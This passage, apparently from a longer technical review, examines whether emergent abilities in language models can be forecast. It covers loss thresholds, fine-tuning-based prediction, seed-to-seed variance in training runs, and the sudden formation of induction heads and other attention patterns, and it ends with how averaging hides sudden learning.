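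A loss threshold is of limited use for forecasting. Du and colleagues trained models past a loss of 2.2 to find that an ability appears there. Once researchers know the threshold, they can use the power law for loss to calculate how large a model must be to reach it. But the number doesn't carry over to other models, because loss depends on the training text and on how a model divides it into tokens. The similar figure of 2.1 for the OPT models may be a coincidence.

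### Moving the jump with extra training

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to find the threshold using only models that still perform at chance. They fine-tuned saved copies of OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, training them further on examples of the task. The fine-tuned models began to beat chance at a higher loss, and so earlier in pretraining, than models that saw only a few examples in the prompt. With more fine-tuning examples, they began to beat chance even earlier.

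They describe the score with two straight lines that meet at a bend:

score = *A* × max(*E* − loss, 0) + *B*

Here *B* is the score before the bend, *A* is the slope after it, and *E* is the loss at which it occurs. The position of the bend depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, *D*:

*E* = *k*(log *D*)^α + *C*

where *k*, α and *C* are constants fitted to the task. The forecaster fine-tunes weak models on various amounts of data, fits both formulas, and then reduces *D* to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. The resulting *E* is the predicted threshold for models with no fine-tuning.

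Using only the 3-billion-parameter copies, the method predicted the threshold to within 0.1 units of loss on MMLU, GSM8K, a common-sense test and a grammar test. To see how early it could have made these predictions, Snell and colleagues removed the most advanced copies one after another. The forecasts stayed accurate with about a quarter of the compute needed to reach the threshold on MMLU and GSM8K, but required about half on the other two tasks.

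A 0.1 error in the predicted loss threshold can mean a large error in model size. In a further trial, they fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 2 models on APPS, a set of hard programming problems that even the 70-billion-parameter version almost never solved. The predicted threshold was only 0.15 units of loss away, but they calculated that reaching it would take about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They had no larger model in the series to test this prediction.

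OpenAI forecast GPT-4's coding performance across a much larger gap in compute. Snell and colleagues say that the company extrapolated from models trained with 1,000 times less compute, while Hu and colleagues put the difference at more than 10,000 times. But Snell and colleagues class this as forecasting an ability that the smaller models already had, which is easier than predicting when a score will first rise above chance. Berti and colleagues note that OpenAI didn't disclose its method and that it acknowledged some abilities remained unpredictable. One was hindsight neglect, a task on which larger models had scored worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

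The fine-tuning result does not settle whether small models already have the ability. Snell and colleagues say that fine-tuning might either bring out something already present or speed up a change inside the model. Fine-tuning moves the threshold but does not remove it. Their curves still bend afterward, and models that have not reached the bend gain almost nothing beyond simple habits such as giving the most common answer.

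Researchers can also look for hidden growth inside a network. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, trained four very small models, with 0.4 to 57 million parameters outside their token tables, and tested whether they had learned who did what to whom in a sentence. They froze the main part of each model and trained a simple readout to find the answer in its internal activity. The readout scored 12 points higher on the smallest model than on an untrained network of the same design, and 19 points higher on the largest, with no jump in between. They also let the token tables adjust to the task, so some of the score reflects new learning. The result shows gradual growth in these models, but it isn't a forecast because nobody has tied it to a later jump in a test score.

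### Why many forecasts fail

Much of the difficulty in predicting scores on multiple-choice tests comes from the wrong answers. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, give the example of a model that assigns a probability of 0.4 to the right one of four options. If it spreads the other 0.6 evenly, each wrong option gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If it puts all 0.6 on one wrong option, it answers incorrectly. Predicting a larger model's score therefore also requires predicting how it will divide probability among the wrong answers.

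They measured the effect in five families of models on twelve benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 on about 90 per cent of questions. When they used the right answer's share of the probability given to the listed options instead, only 40 per cent of questions had a correlation that high. The correlations weakened again when they converted these shares into right-or-wrong grades. The Brier score was hardly more predictable than the shares, because it also depends on the wrong answers.

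The drop from 90 to 40 per cent comes mostly from scores that rise and fall as compute grows, rather than from sharp jumps. The share of probability is continuous, and the correlation measures whether models keep the same order on score as on compute, so a steep but steady rise would leave it high. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option on each question, but for any given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones can vary by several orders of magnitude.

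Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, estimated how often task scores can be forecast from loss. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores closely followed a simple function of loss on only 18 of them, or 39 per cent. This does not mean that the other 61 per cent of abilities appear suddenly, because those 28 tasks include some on which scores jumped and others on which they fell, rose and fell, fluctuated, or showed no trend.

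Some of the failures depend on the experimental setup. On a common-sense test, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another, and the studies differed in details such as the number of answer choices. On a set of yes-or-no questions, one study found no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. Lourie and colleagues also found that changing the text used to measure loss could reverse which training data looked better. This result is compatible with the single curve Du and colleagues found, because their models all used the same data, tokens and design.

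An apparent kink in a scaling curve for loss may mean that the small models were badly tuned. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models with 4 to 34 million parameters under many different settings, such as learning rates, and tried to predict the loss of a model with 268 million. With 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they couldn't recover a usable scaling law. With 64 the law was visible, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models are more sensitive to these settings. Only 7.9 per cent of combinations came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million.

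Better tuning helps researchers predict a model's loss, but they still have to work out what a model with that loss can do. Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, and they acknowledge that people often can't say in advance what those abilities will be.

### Whether a successful forecast implies gradual growth

PassUntil gives the clearest evidence of hidden growth, because it counts correct answers that small models produce. Forecasts based on loss or fine-tuning are weaker evidence. A steadily falling loss could let people predict when an ability will appear even if nothing resembling it exists beforehand, just as a thermometer lets a cook predict when water will boil before any of it does.

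A failed forecast is just as hard to interpret. Probability may have shifted among the wrong answers, the small models may have been badly tuned, or a faster-growing circuit may have taken over. Only the last involves a change in how the model solves the task. The forecast may also have failed by chance. Hu, Du, Snell and their colleagues all treat a trained model as representative of its size and training data, but a model trained from another random seed might have scored quite differently.

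## Chance differences between training runs

Researchers usually test what a model of a certain size can do by training just one. Zhao and colleagues think many of the sudden jumps on scaling curves come from luck with the random seed. On some tasks, they found that runs at a single model size split into two groups, one that had learned the skill and one that hadn't, with few runs in between. Larger models were usually more likely to learn the skill, and the odds improved gradually. A scaling curve with one run per size doesn't show this gradual improvement because it records only whether each run succeeded.

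In a made-up example, successful runs score 95 per cent, failed runs score 5 per cent, and only the share of successful runs changes with model size.

| Model size | Runs that succeed | Mean score | Commonest score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest | 30% | 32% | 5% |
| Second | 45% | 45.5% | 5% |
| Third | 60% | 59% | 95% |
| Largest | 75% | 72.5% | 95% |

The mean score rises by 13.5 points with each increase in size. The most common score jumps from 5 to 95 per cent between the second and third sizes, even though the odds change no faster there than between other sizes.

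Someone who trains one model at each of these sizes has a 43 per cent chance of getting an emergence curve, with low scores up to some size and high scores from then on. The chance that the score drops at least once as size increases is 47 per cent. Otherwise, all four runs succeed or all four fail. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this chance variation is why scores on some BIG-bench tasks go up and down as models grow. But luck can't fully explain an ability that appears at one size and in every larger model, unless success is almost certain from that size on.

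Using the same seed at every size doesn't solve the problem, because the starting weights a seed produces for a small network have no meaningful relation to those it produces for a large one.

### Hundreds of runs at each size

Zhao and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks that small networks can learn within hours. In the counting task, the network receives two numbers, such as 5 and 9, and writes every number from the first to the second. In the addition task, it writes the sum from the last digit to the first, so it can compute each carry before using it, and labels in the text help it match up the digits. They varied the number of layers and, separately, the number of attention heads (attention calculations that run side by side) per layer. For each size, they trained 250 networks on counting and 200 on addition, each from a different seed.

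Networks trained to count sequences of up to 30 numbers were tested on sequences of 60, and networks trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits were tested on 40-digit numbers. A network can't pass by using methods that work only at the lengths it was trained on, so the tests give some evidence of whether it has learned a general method.

To illustrate the role of chance, Zhao and colleagues chose the random seeds on a counting task whose scaling curves had the highest breakthroughness and the highest linearity. One curve jumps while the other climbs steadily, though the training data and settings were the same. The extremes of 250 noisy curves would differ a lot even if the runs did not fall into two groups, so the full distributions, which have two peaks at many model sizes, are better evidence. On addition, the most common accuracy jumped at a certain size, while the mean rose more smoothly.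 Both the share of runs with more than 20 per cent accuracy and the average score of those runs grew gradually, except between two and three layers.

### Two groups under a continuous measure

These scores require the whole answer to be right, and the *Mirage* paper showed how such a rule can turn steady progress into a jump. Zhao and colleagues therefore also scored the networks by the loss on the worst token of each answer:

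error = average over problems of (highest loss on any token in the answer)

They computed each token's loss with the correct earlier tokens in place, so one mistake couldn't spoil the rest of the answer. They used the loss on the worst token because an average over all tokens can hide a failure on one of them. If a network gives 39 of the correct tokens a probability of 0.99 and one a probability of 0.01, its average loss is only about 0.12, but its loss on the worst token is 4.6.

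The addition runs still formed two groups. On counting, the failed runs were more spread out, but they still produced a visible bump.

A continuous measure can still produce an artefact, because a steep enough formula can make one group of networks look like two. But this measure uses the loss directly, and *Mirage* assumes that the loss falls smoothly with size. On these tasks, two networks of the same size can have very different losses on the tokens that matter, so a smooth curve can at best describe their average, and changing the metric can't remove every jump.

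### The smallest network that can learn the skill

On addition, the smallest networks all failed. Highly successful runs appeared once the networks had three layers, or two heads per layer, and they formed a separate high-scoring group from the start rather than gradually splitting off from the low-scoring one. As the networks grew further, the share of runs in the high-scoring group rose gradually, and success became the most common result only at larger sizes. On counting, one-layer networks were nearly perfect at the lengths they had trained on, but all failed at a length of 60 numbers, however many heads they had.

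Zhao and colleagues define the minimum capacity for a skill as the model size at which the second group appears. If they are right, the 2022 emergence results don't show how large a model has to be to learn a skill. GPT-3 began to do three-digit arithmetic at 13 billion parameters, but a smaller version with a more favorable random seed might have learned it too.

The evidence that success appears abruptly at three layers is weaker than the evidence that runs fall into two groups. Layers come in whole numbers, so there is nothing to test between two and three. Even if all 200 runs at some size fail, the true success rate could be as high as about 1.5 per cent. An appendix to the paper also lists two-layer networks among those with the clearest split on addition, which is hard to reconcile with a threshold at three layers.

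### Why larger networks may be luckier

Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, offer one reason why size could improve the odds. They trained networks on a puzzle in which a few of many switches control a light bulb, and flipping any one of those few always changes whether the bulb is on. The network has to learn from examples which switches matter. Knowing only some of them doesn't help it predict whether the bulb is on, so it gets very little sign that it is on the right track.

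They argue that a wide network searches in parallel. Each neuron, one of the small units that make up a layer, starts with random weights, and a few happen to start with weights that let them find the right switches from relatively few examples. In a simplified version, each of *r* neurons has an independent chance *q* of such a lucky start, and the network succeeds if at least one neuron has it:

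chance of success = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*r*

If *q* is one in a thousand, a network with 100 neurons succeeds about 10 per cent of the time, one with 1,000 neurons 63 per cent of the time, and one with 10,000 almost always. The success rate rises smoothly with width. Edelman and colleagues ran about 200,000 training runs and found that wider networks did succeed more often, although adding training examples sometimes made success less likely.

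### When the average falls with size

When Zhao and colleagues widened four-layer networks from 1 head to 16, mean accuracy on the counting task fell and then rose again. The mean dipped because fewer runs succeeded at the intermediate widths. Among the runs with more than 50 per cent accuracy, average accuracy improved throughout.

To see how this works, suppose that failed runs always score 5 per cent and that three sizes of network give these results:

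| Model size | Runs that succeed | Mean score of successful runs | Mean score of all runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 60% | 80% | 50% |
| Medium | 40% | 90% | 39% |
| Large | 70% | 95% | 68% |

The same effect might explain some reports of inverse scaling in large language models, though Zhao and colleagues observed it only in small networks.

They don't explain why the odds fell. *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Saphra and Kakade, 2024), an earlier version of the work, reported that depth affects the odds of success while width improves the successful runs. In the later counting results, width affects the odds as well. Some of the change in the odds, whether up or down, could reflect how well the learning rate suits each network size. Every counting network used the same rate, and Lourie and colleagues found that small networks are much more sensitive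 to such settings than large ones.

### Rules of grammar and answers by letter

A grammar task shows that the odds don't always change gradually. Zhao and colleagues trained networks to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit both of two rules, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front or moving the main one. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the first rule produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" and the second produces the correct question, "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" The training data also included sentences that the networks only had to copy, which could nudge them towards either rule.

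When 10 per cent of those sentences favoured the correct rule, mean accuracy on the deciding cases jumped from near zero to about 80 per cent. Averaging over 80 seeds did not smooth out this jump. Network size affected the spread of scores. Three-layer networks clustered around 70 per cent, while most six-layer networks scored 100 per cent by consistently applying the correct rule and a few scored 0 by consistently applying a wrong one.

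Zhao and colleagues ran a test on real language models, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer with random numbers, then trained the whole model further on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture, although an appendix gives 20 runs per mixture for the larger model.

Most copies of the smaller model scored close to zero when MMLU questions made up 5 per cent of the mixture. At 10 per cent, the copies split into one group near zero and another scoring 25 per cent or above. At more than 20 per cent, every copy scored at roughly the level of guessing or better. The larger model consistently reached that level with 10 per cent. Zhao and colleagues checked the split in the smaller model with Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of results departs from the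 closest distribution with a single peak. The test rejected a single peak for the loss on MMLU (*p* < 0.001), but the training loss of the 80 copies formed one smooth peak.

But random guessing scores 25 per cent, so a copy could join the upper group just by learning to answer with a valid letter. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that only copies above 25 per cent had recovered some knowledge of the subjects. Their broader claim that each model firmly knows or doesn't know a concept is therefore hard to accept, at least for MMLU, where the copies split mostly by whether they had learned the answer format.

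### Training whole language models again

The Qwen copies shared nearly all their starting weights, so they may not show how much fully independent models would differ. A few groups have trained language models from scratch several times, with mixed results. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, added nine runs to the original one at each of five sizes of the Pythia models, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Benchmark scores were mostly consistent across runs, but the models agreed only moderately on individual questions. Only two of the 50 runs were unusual. On the hardest tests, models of every size scored no better than chance. On a narrower repetition task, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found that some small Pythia runs never learned it, while all ten runs did at both 160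 and 410 million parameters.

In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their starting weights. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, the models averaged 70.1 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, so they did not split into high-scoring and low-scoring groups. But training stopped after 210 billion tokens, when all ten were still scoring at chance level on multiple-choice MMLU. A separate 13-billion-parameter model improved sharply on that test at around 800 billion tokens, both in accuracy and in the probability it gave to the right answer. The ten runs may have ended too early for a split to appear.

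Other retraining experiments found more variation. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained 1.3-billion-parameter models from eight seeds and found large differences on some benchmarks even when the data came in the same order, though HellaSwag scores were again fairly stable. Overall loss seems to vary much less. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found a standard deviation in loss of only about 0.008 across five runs of a 300-million-parameter model. A forecast could therefore predict the loss of every run correctly without identifying which runs had learned a particular skill.

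It is unclear whether luck matters less in the largest models. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token probabilities of models trained from different random seeds. Late in training, larger models became more alike again, but smaller ones never did. This comparison averages over ordinary text, so it could miss disagreement on a rare skill. O'Keeffe (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving*, trained a program to solve equations using rewards. At ten times his original scale, the runs began to split between those that mastered the task and those that got stuck in a poor strategy.

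Even ten runs are often too few to tell whether the results form two groups. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), ten runs on the hardest setting clustered near 0.09 and 0.80, yet the dip test gave *p* = 0.07, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. Ten runs also leave the success rate uncertain. If five succeed, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 81 per cent.

Zhao and colleagues advise against relying on a single model to show what a given size can do, but training a frontier model many times would cost far too much, so there is usually only one to test. Tests show what that model can do, but it is risky to assume that another model of the same size would do the same, particularly if the first one failed.

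A failed run might also have succeeded with more training. Zhao and colleagues stopped training the addition networks after at most 30,000 steps, by which time the networks had mastered problems of the lengths in their training data. If networks learn the general method at random times, those that would have learned it after the cutoff count as failures. The runs would then split into successes and failures even if every network would eventually have learned the method.

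## Attention patterns that form suddenly during training

Training curves show when a network learns a skill. On several of them, a skill appears within a small part of the run, at about the same time as an attention pattern that the skill relies on.

### Heads that copy what came before

The best-known example is the induction head. Suppose a story mentions "Mrs Dursley" and the word "Mrs" comes up again later. A model can guess "Dursley" by finding the earlier "Mrs" and copying the word after it. In a transformer, the attention-based design behind most language models, this takes two attention heads in different layers:

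1. At every token, the first head attends to the token just before it and adds information about that token to the network's record of the current one. The record for "Dursley" now includes the fact that "Mrs" preceded it.
2. At the new "Mrs", the second head attends to tokens whose records show that "Mrs" preceded them, and so picks out "Dursley".
3. The second head raises the probability of "Dursley" as the next token.

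The second head is the induction head. It depends on the first head, which must be in an earlier layer, so an ordinary one-layer transformer can't form an induction head. Because the rule works for any pair of tokens, researchers detect induction heads by giving the model a repeated sequence of random tokens.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, gave the first evidence that these heads form within a short window. They followed 34 transformers through training and measured in-context learning, meaning how much better a model predicts when it has more preceding text. Their score was the gap between the loss at the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. The gap stayed below 0.15 until the models had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens, reached roughly 0.4 by 5 billion, and then hardly changed. Because the loss is a logarithm, a gap of 0.4 means that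 a model typically gives the right token 1.5 times as much probability late in a text as near the start. Induction heads formed in the same window, when the loss curve also had a visible bump. One-layer models had no bump, formed no induction heads and acquired little in-context learning.

Olsson and colleagues tested whether induction heads cause in-context learning or only form at the same time. They changed the architecture so that a head could match each token partly by the token before it, a job the first head normally does. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier. They also switched off individual heads in small trained models. In models made only of attention layers, switching off the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning.

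The evidence for large models is weaker. "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" includes no tests that switch off attention heads in its largest models. For some models it uses as few as 15 saved copies from a training run, so a coincidence in timing is less informative. The paper also suggests another explanation, that models learned to combine layers in general during this window, which made both induction heads and other useful mechanisms possible. The flat score afterwards doesn't show that models had finished learning to use context. Predictions at the 50th token kept improving, and a model may need new mechanisms to keep its later predictions better than those by the same margin.

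### Grammar in BERT

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) found two successive sudden changes in BERT, a model that learns by filling in hidden words from the text on both sides. Some of BERT's attention heads come to specialise in grammatical links. In "builds ugly nests", one head may connect "nests" with "ugly" and another with "builds". Chen and colleagues measured how well the strongest attention links matched a standard grammatical analysis. They tested the model's grammatical ability with BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs where only one sentence in each pair is acceptable.

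The loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps in runs from different seeds. Grammatical attention rose sharply at the start of this fall and then levelled off. The loss kept falling, and the BLiMP score then took its sharpest turn upwards. Both changes also appeared with continuous measures, so the scoring rule alone can't explain them.

They date each turn by finding the step *t* at which a curve *f* speeds up most:

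[*f*(*t* + Δ) − *f*(*t*)] − [*f*(*t*) − *f*(*t* − Δ)]

where Δ is a fixed number of steps. Any curve that bends has a step where this quantity is largest, so the formula can say which change came first but can't establish that either was sudden. The evidence for suddenness is the steepness of the curves themselves.

To test whether the attention pattern matters, they added a term to the loss that penalised or rewarded attention between grammatically linked words. The results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three seeds, were as follows:

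| Grammatical attention | Loss | BLiMP score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

The penalty seems to have affected grammar in particular rather than making the model worse at everything, since the rewarded model had an even higher loss and no drop in its grammar score. Chen and colleagues conclude that the pattern is necessary for complex grammar. The average scores don't support a conclusion that strong. Guessing would give 50 per cent and the penalised model got 67, so it had learned a fair amount of grammar some other way.

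Under the penalty, the loss also had an earlier break, at around 6,000 steps, which the researchers attribute to a competing strategy for using context. When they lifted the penalty well before that break, grammatical attention spiked earlier and higher than usual. Lifting it during the break made the model worse on every measure, and after a longer penalty the spike never occurred. So the sudden change depended on what the network had already learned, and wasn't inevitable. The advantage of a brief penalty faded in longer runs.

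### Giving an earlier model a later model's attention

Baherwani and colleagues looked for the same link between attention and ability in ordinary language models. They used ten Pythia runs at each of the five sizes. Each task was a single prompt with one correct next token. One prompt gave a string and then repeated it without its last token. The others required the model to repeat a word from earlier in the text, continue a numbered list, or work out which of two people in a sentence was receiving something.

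They define the point of emergence as the first training step at which the correct token is the model's most likely next token. They looked for it with a binary search over saved checkpoints, repeatedly halving the range that must contain the change. This works only if a model never goes back to a wrong answer once it has answered correctly, and they report that none did. They then used the midpoint between the first successful checkpoint and the one before it as the point of emergence.

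Larger models reached this point earlier on average, but models of the same size reached it at very different times. On the string-copying task, the times varied widely even at the two largest sizes, where every seed eventually succeeded. So the split that Zhao and colleagues found between successful and failed runs may partly depend on when training stopped.

Baherwani and colleagues then compared the two copies of the model saved just before and after the point of emergence. They gave both the same prompt, recorded where each attention head in the later copy attended, and forced the matching head in the earlier copy to attend to the same places, leaving the rest of that copy unchanged. They first did this one head at a time to find the 16 heads whose replaced patterns most raised the probability of the correct answer. Replacing the patterns of all 16 together was enough to make the earlier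 copy succeed, while replacing fewer helped less.

The result implies that the earlier copy could already use the information once its attention reached the right tokens. This is good evidence that attention was limiting the model, but the transplant may supply more than a general way of attending that the earlier copy lacked. The later copy computed its attention pattern for that particular prompt, and in a copying task the right token to attend to is the answer itself. In the sentence about two people, one head in the earlier copy attended heavily to "John". After the change, it attended mostly to "Mary", the correct answer. The transplanted pattern therefore includes the result of whatever calculation led the later copy to choose Mary.

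### How short the jumps are

After the first 512 steps, the saved Pythia copies are 1,000 steps apart. Each step covers about two million tokens, so the model reads roughly two billion tokens between copies. Olsson and colleagues' whole window lasted only 2.5 billion tokens. A change that takes up the entire gap between two Pythia copies looks like a vertical jump on the graph, even if it would look gradual with a hundred copies saved within that gap. These curves show that an ability arrives within a small part of a 143,000-step run, but not how gradually it arrives within that part. Baherwani and colleagues also trained some 160-million-parameter models themselves and tested them every ten steps, but those runs lasted only 5,000 steps, and string copying never appeared.

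One argument that the jumps are not an effect of the metric is that the probability of the correct token also rises abruptly, and probability is continuous. However, early progress is hard to see on a graph of probability. If the probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the curve still looks flat, though the loss on that token has fallen by 4.6. A further rise from 0.01 to 0.9 takes up nearly the full height of the graph but lowers the loss by only 4.5. A plot of the loss would show whether the model was improving before the jump.

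Using one prompt per task also limits the claim. In an appendix, different prompts for the same task became solvable at different times, so an average over many prompts would rise more gradually than any one of them. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that a model may learn how to copy all at once but learn when to copy prompt by prompt. As evidence, they compared the 16 most important heads for pairs of string-copying prompts in the largest models. The pairs shared six heads on average, nearly five times what chance would produce. But the overlap ranged from ten heads in one seed to two in another, which is hardly more than chance, so in some runs it isn't clear that one mechanism serves the whole task.

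### What grows while the loss is flat

Artificial tasks avoid some of these problems because the experimenter knows the right attention pattern and can save copies of the model as often as needed. In one of Baherwani and colleagues' tasks, a one-layer transformer sees 16 random bits and has to produce 16 more. Each output bit indicates whether the number of ones among three of the input bits is odd or even. Each output bit has its own set of three input bits, which stays the same throughout training. A grid of 16 rows can describe the whole task, with each row marking the three inputs that determine one output.

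The total loss fell in sharp drops separated by long flat stretches. When Baherwani and colleagues separated the loss by output bit, they found that each drop came from the network learning one row. In the drop they examined most closely, two heads spread their attention almost evenly at step 2,500, but by step 3,000 both heads were concentrating on the inputs in that row. Networks with different seeds learned the rows in a different order. When the researchers biased every head's attention towards the correct inputs, the network learned the task smoothly and almost at once.

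Finding the right inputs gets harder as the number of possible combinations grows. There are 560 ways to choose three bits out of 16, but 12,870 ways to choose eight, and with eight the network made almost no progress in 10,000 steps. In another task, each output depended on a few adjacent coloured cells in an earlier row. The loss fell smoothly with short rows but abruptly with longer ones, even though the rule was no more complicated. When the network was pushed towards the right cells, the loss stayed flat at the start for only about 100 steps, whatever the row length.

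Baherwani and colleagues tracked the entropy of the heads' attention, which is higher when attention is spread more evenly. Entropy fell at the same time as the loss, which makes the attention pattern seem to form suddenly too. But entropy changes little when attention first moves away from an even spread. If a head raises the share of attention on the three correct bits from 19 to 30 per cent, its entropy falls by only 1.3 per cent.

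Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, used a more direct measure, the share of attention on the correct positions. Their network received 16 numbers and had to write the first one, then the sum of each neighbouring pair, with sums wrapping around to zero after 16. It soon learned to copy the first number, but for the rest it mostly repeated itself. Between steps 50 and 150, the loss hardly moved while the share of attention on the correct positions rose noticeably. Over the whole run, it climbed from near 0 to near 0.8, more gradually than accuracy did.

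They then changed the attention directly. Multiplying it by ten at the correct positions shortened the flat stretch, and halving it lengthened the stretch. When they gave a new network the finished attention pattern and trained only the later layers, there was no significant flat stretch. A network that started with finished versions of the other main parts still went through one. The share of attention is therefore a progress measure in the full sense, because it grows before the jump and changing it changes when the jump happens. They leave open why the network takes so long to find the pattern.

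Early in training, language models show at least one symptom of the stuck networks, nearly identical internal representations of different tokens. In OLMo 2 7B, Gopalani and Hu found that the average similarity between these representations was about 0.93 at step 150, on a scale with a maximum of 1, and 0.43 by step 600. *Abrupt Learning in Transformers* (Gopalani, Lubana and Hu, 2024) describes a different kind of stuck behaviour in a BERT model that had to fill in missing entries in a grid of numbers. The model copied its input until the loss suddenly dropped, when its attention patterns also became interpretable.

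Networks without attention can also make progress that their accuracy doesn't show. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, mostly used such networks to study the puzzle in which a few of many switches control a light bulb. Accuracy typically stayed at chance for a long time and then shot up. A network that tried combinations at random would produce a similar curve, but it would sometimes succeed right away, and none did in a million runs. The time to success also depended mainly on the starting weights rather than on which examples the network saw.

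"Hidden Progress in Deep Learning" argues that the network makes progress from the start because the slope of the loss is slightly different for the switches that matter. When three of 50 switches matter, the difference can be about one part in 50, which is too small to see in a few examples but consistent enough to accumulate. The paper reports that the weights moved further from their starting values while the loss was flat, and that this distance grew differently when the network was trained on meaningless labels.

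A simplified network shows how continuous growth can produce a jump. Sort the switches into three groups with one relevant switch in each, and let the network add up its weighted switches within each group and multiply the three totals. If every weight starts at 1, the equations of Barak and colleagues leave the irrelevant weights unchanged, while each relevant weight *w* grows at a rate equal to the product of the other two:

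rate of growth = *w*²

so *w* = 1/(1 − *t*), where *t* runs from 0 to 1 over the course of training. For groups of 10,000 switches, this gives approximately:

| Share of training time | Weight on each relevant switch | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1 | 50% |
| 50% | 2 | 50% |
| 90% | 10 | 50% |
| 97% | 33 | 51% |
| 99% | 100 | 66% |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | nearly 100% |

In each group, the relevant switch has to outweigh the combined noise of 9,999 others, which is typically about 100. Accuracy therefore stays at chance until the switch's weight gets close to 100. The weight doubles in the first half of the run, while accuracy is still at chance. But it grows faster the larger it gets, so most of its growth also comes at the end. Tracking the weight therefore gives only a faint early warning, and only to someone who knows which weights to watch.

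### Whether copying counts as understanding

Researchers cannot tell what a model has understood just from where it attends. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, argue that attention patterns alone reveal too little about how information moves through a network, and that researchers have to intervene to find out. The experiments on induction heads, BERT and Pythia include such interventions, so they support claims about what a model needs for a task, but they don't establish whether the task requires understanding.

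If understanding means handling new cases with a general method, an induction head arguably shows some understanding. It can complete a repeated sequence of random tokens that never occurred in training, which memorised phrases alone wouldn't allow. But the method ignores what the words mean. Olsson and colleagues tested their models on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, where "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears. While induction heads were forming, the models got worse at predicting "Potter" because they now predicted another "Dursley". The sentence just before is about the Potters, so a person following the story would find the name much less surprising.

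Olsson and colleagues think the same heads also match passages that are similar in meaning rather than identical, and then predict a similar continuation. They found heads that do this in their models. If a large model's ability to use context depends on such heads, it could keep improving long after they form, as the model gets better at matching similar passages.

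## How averaging hides sudden learning in animals, people and language models

A language model's overall loss can fall smoothly even while individual skills, such as copying a repeated sequence, appear within a small part of training. The loss is an average, and the average of many sudden steps is smooth if the steps happen at different times. Psychologists faced the same problem in studies of groups of animals and people decades before anyone trained a language model, and they developed ways to test whether a gradual average hides sudden learning.

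### How sudden steps make a smooth average

Suppose every learner in a group starts at 50 per cent, the score for guessing between two answers, and at some point jumps to 100 per cent. Then at any time *t*,

average score = 50% + 50% × (share of learners who have jumped by time *t*)

The shape of the average depends only on when the learners jump. If they all jump on the same day, the average jumps too. If their jumps are spread over a month, the average climbs for a month, passing through 75 per cent even though no learner ever performs at that level.

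Smith and Ell (2015) simulated 50 learners in *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, each completing 100 blocks of six trials. Each learner's chance of a correct answer stayed near 50 per cent until a randomly chosen block and was close to 100 per cent from then on. The group's average rose gradually over the session, although none of the 50 had learned gradually.

An old puzzle in learning theory shows how little the average can reveal. A learner has to choose between two answers and hears the right one after every trial. On a gradual theory, each trial removes a fifth of her remaining chance of error. On an all-or-none theory, she guesses until she learns the answer completely, which has a one-in-five chance of happening after each trial, and then she never makes another mistake. The chance that she is still guessing on trial *n* is 0.8^(*n*−1), and guesses are wrong half the time, so

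error rate on trial *n* = 0.5 × 0.8^(*n*−1)

The gradual theory gives the same formula. Both theories predict errors on 50 per cent of first trials, 20 per cent of fifth trials and 7 per cent of tenth trials, so no amount of data on the average error rate can distinguish between them.

Individual records can distinguish the gradual theory from the all-or-none theory, because an error means something different under each. On the gradual theory, a learner who makes an error on trial 5 already knows a good deal and was unlucky, and her chance of being right on trial 6 is 84 per cent. On the all-or-none theory, she was still guessing. She then has a 20 per cent chance of learning the answer, and if she doesn't learn it, a 50 per cent chance of guessing correctly on trial 6, so her total chance of being right is 60 per cent.

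| Trial | Error rate (both theories) | Success just after an error (gradual) | Success just after an error (all-or-none) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 60% | 60% |
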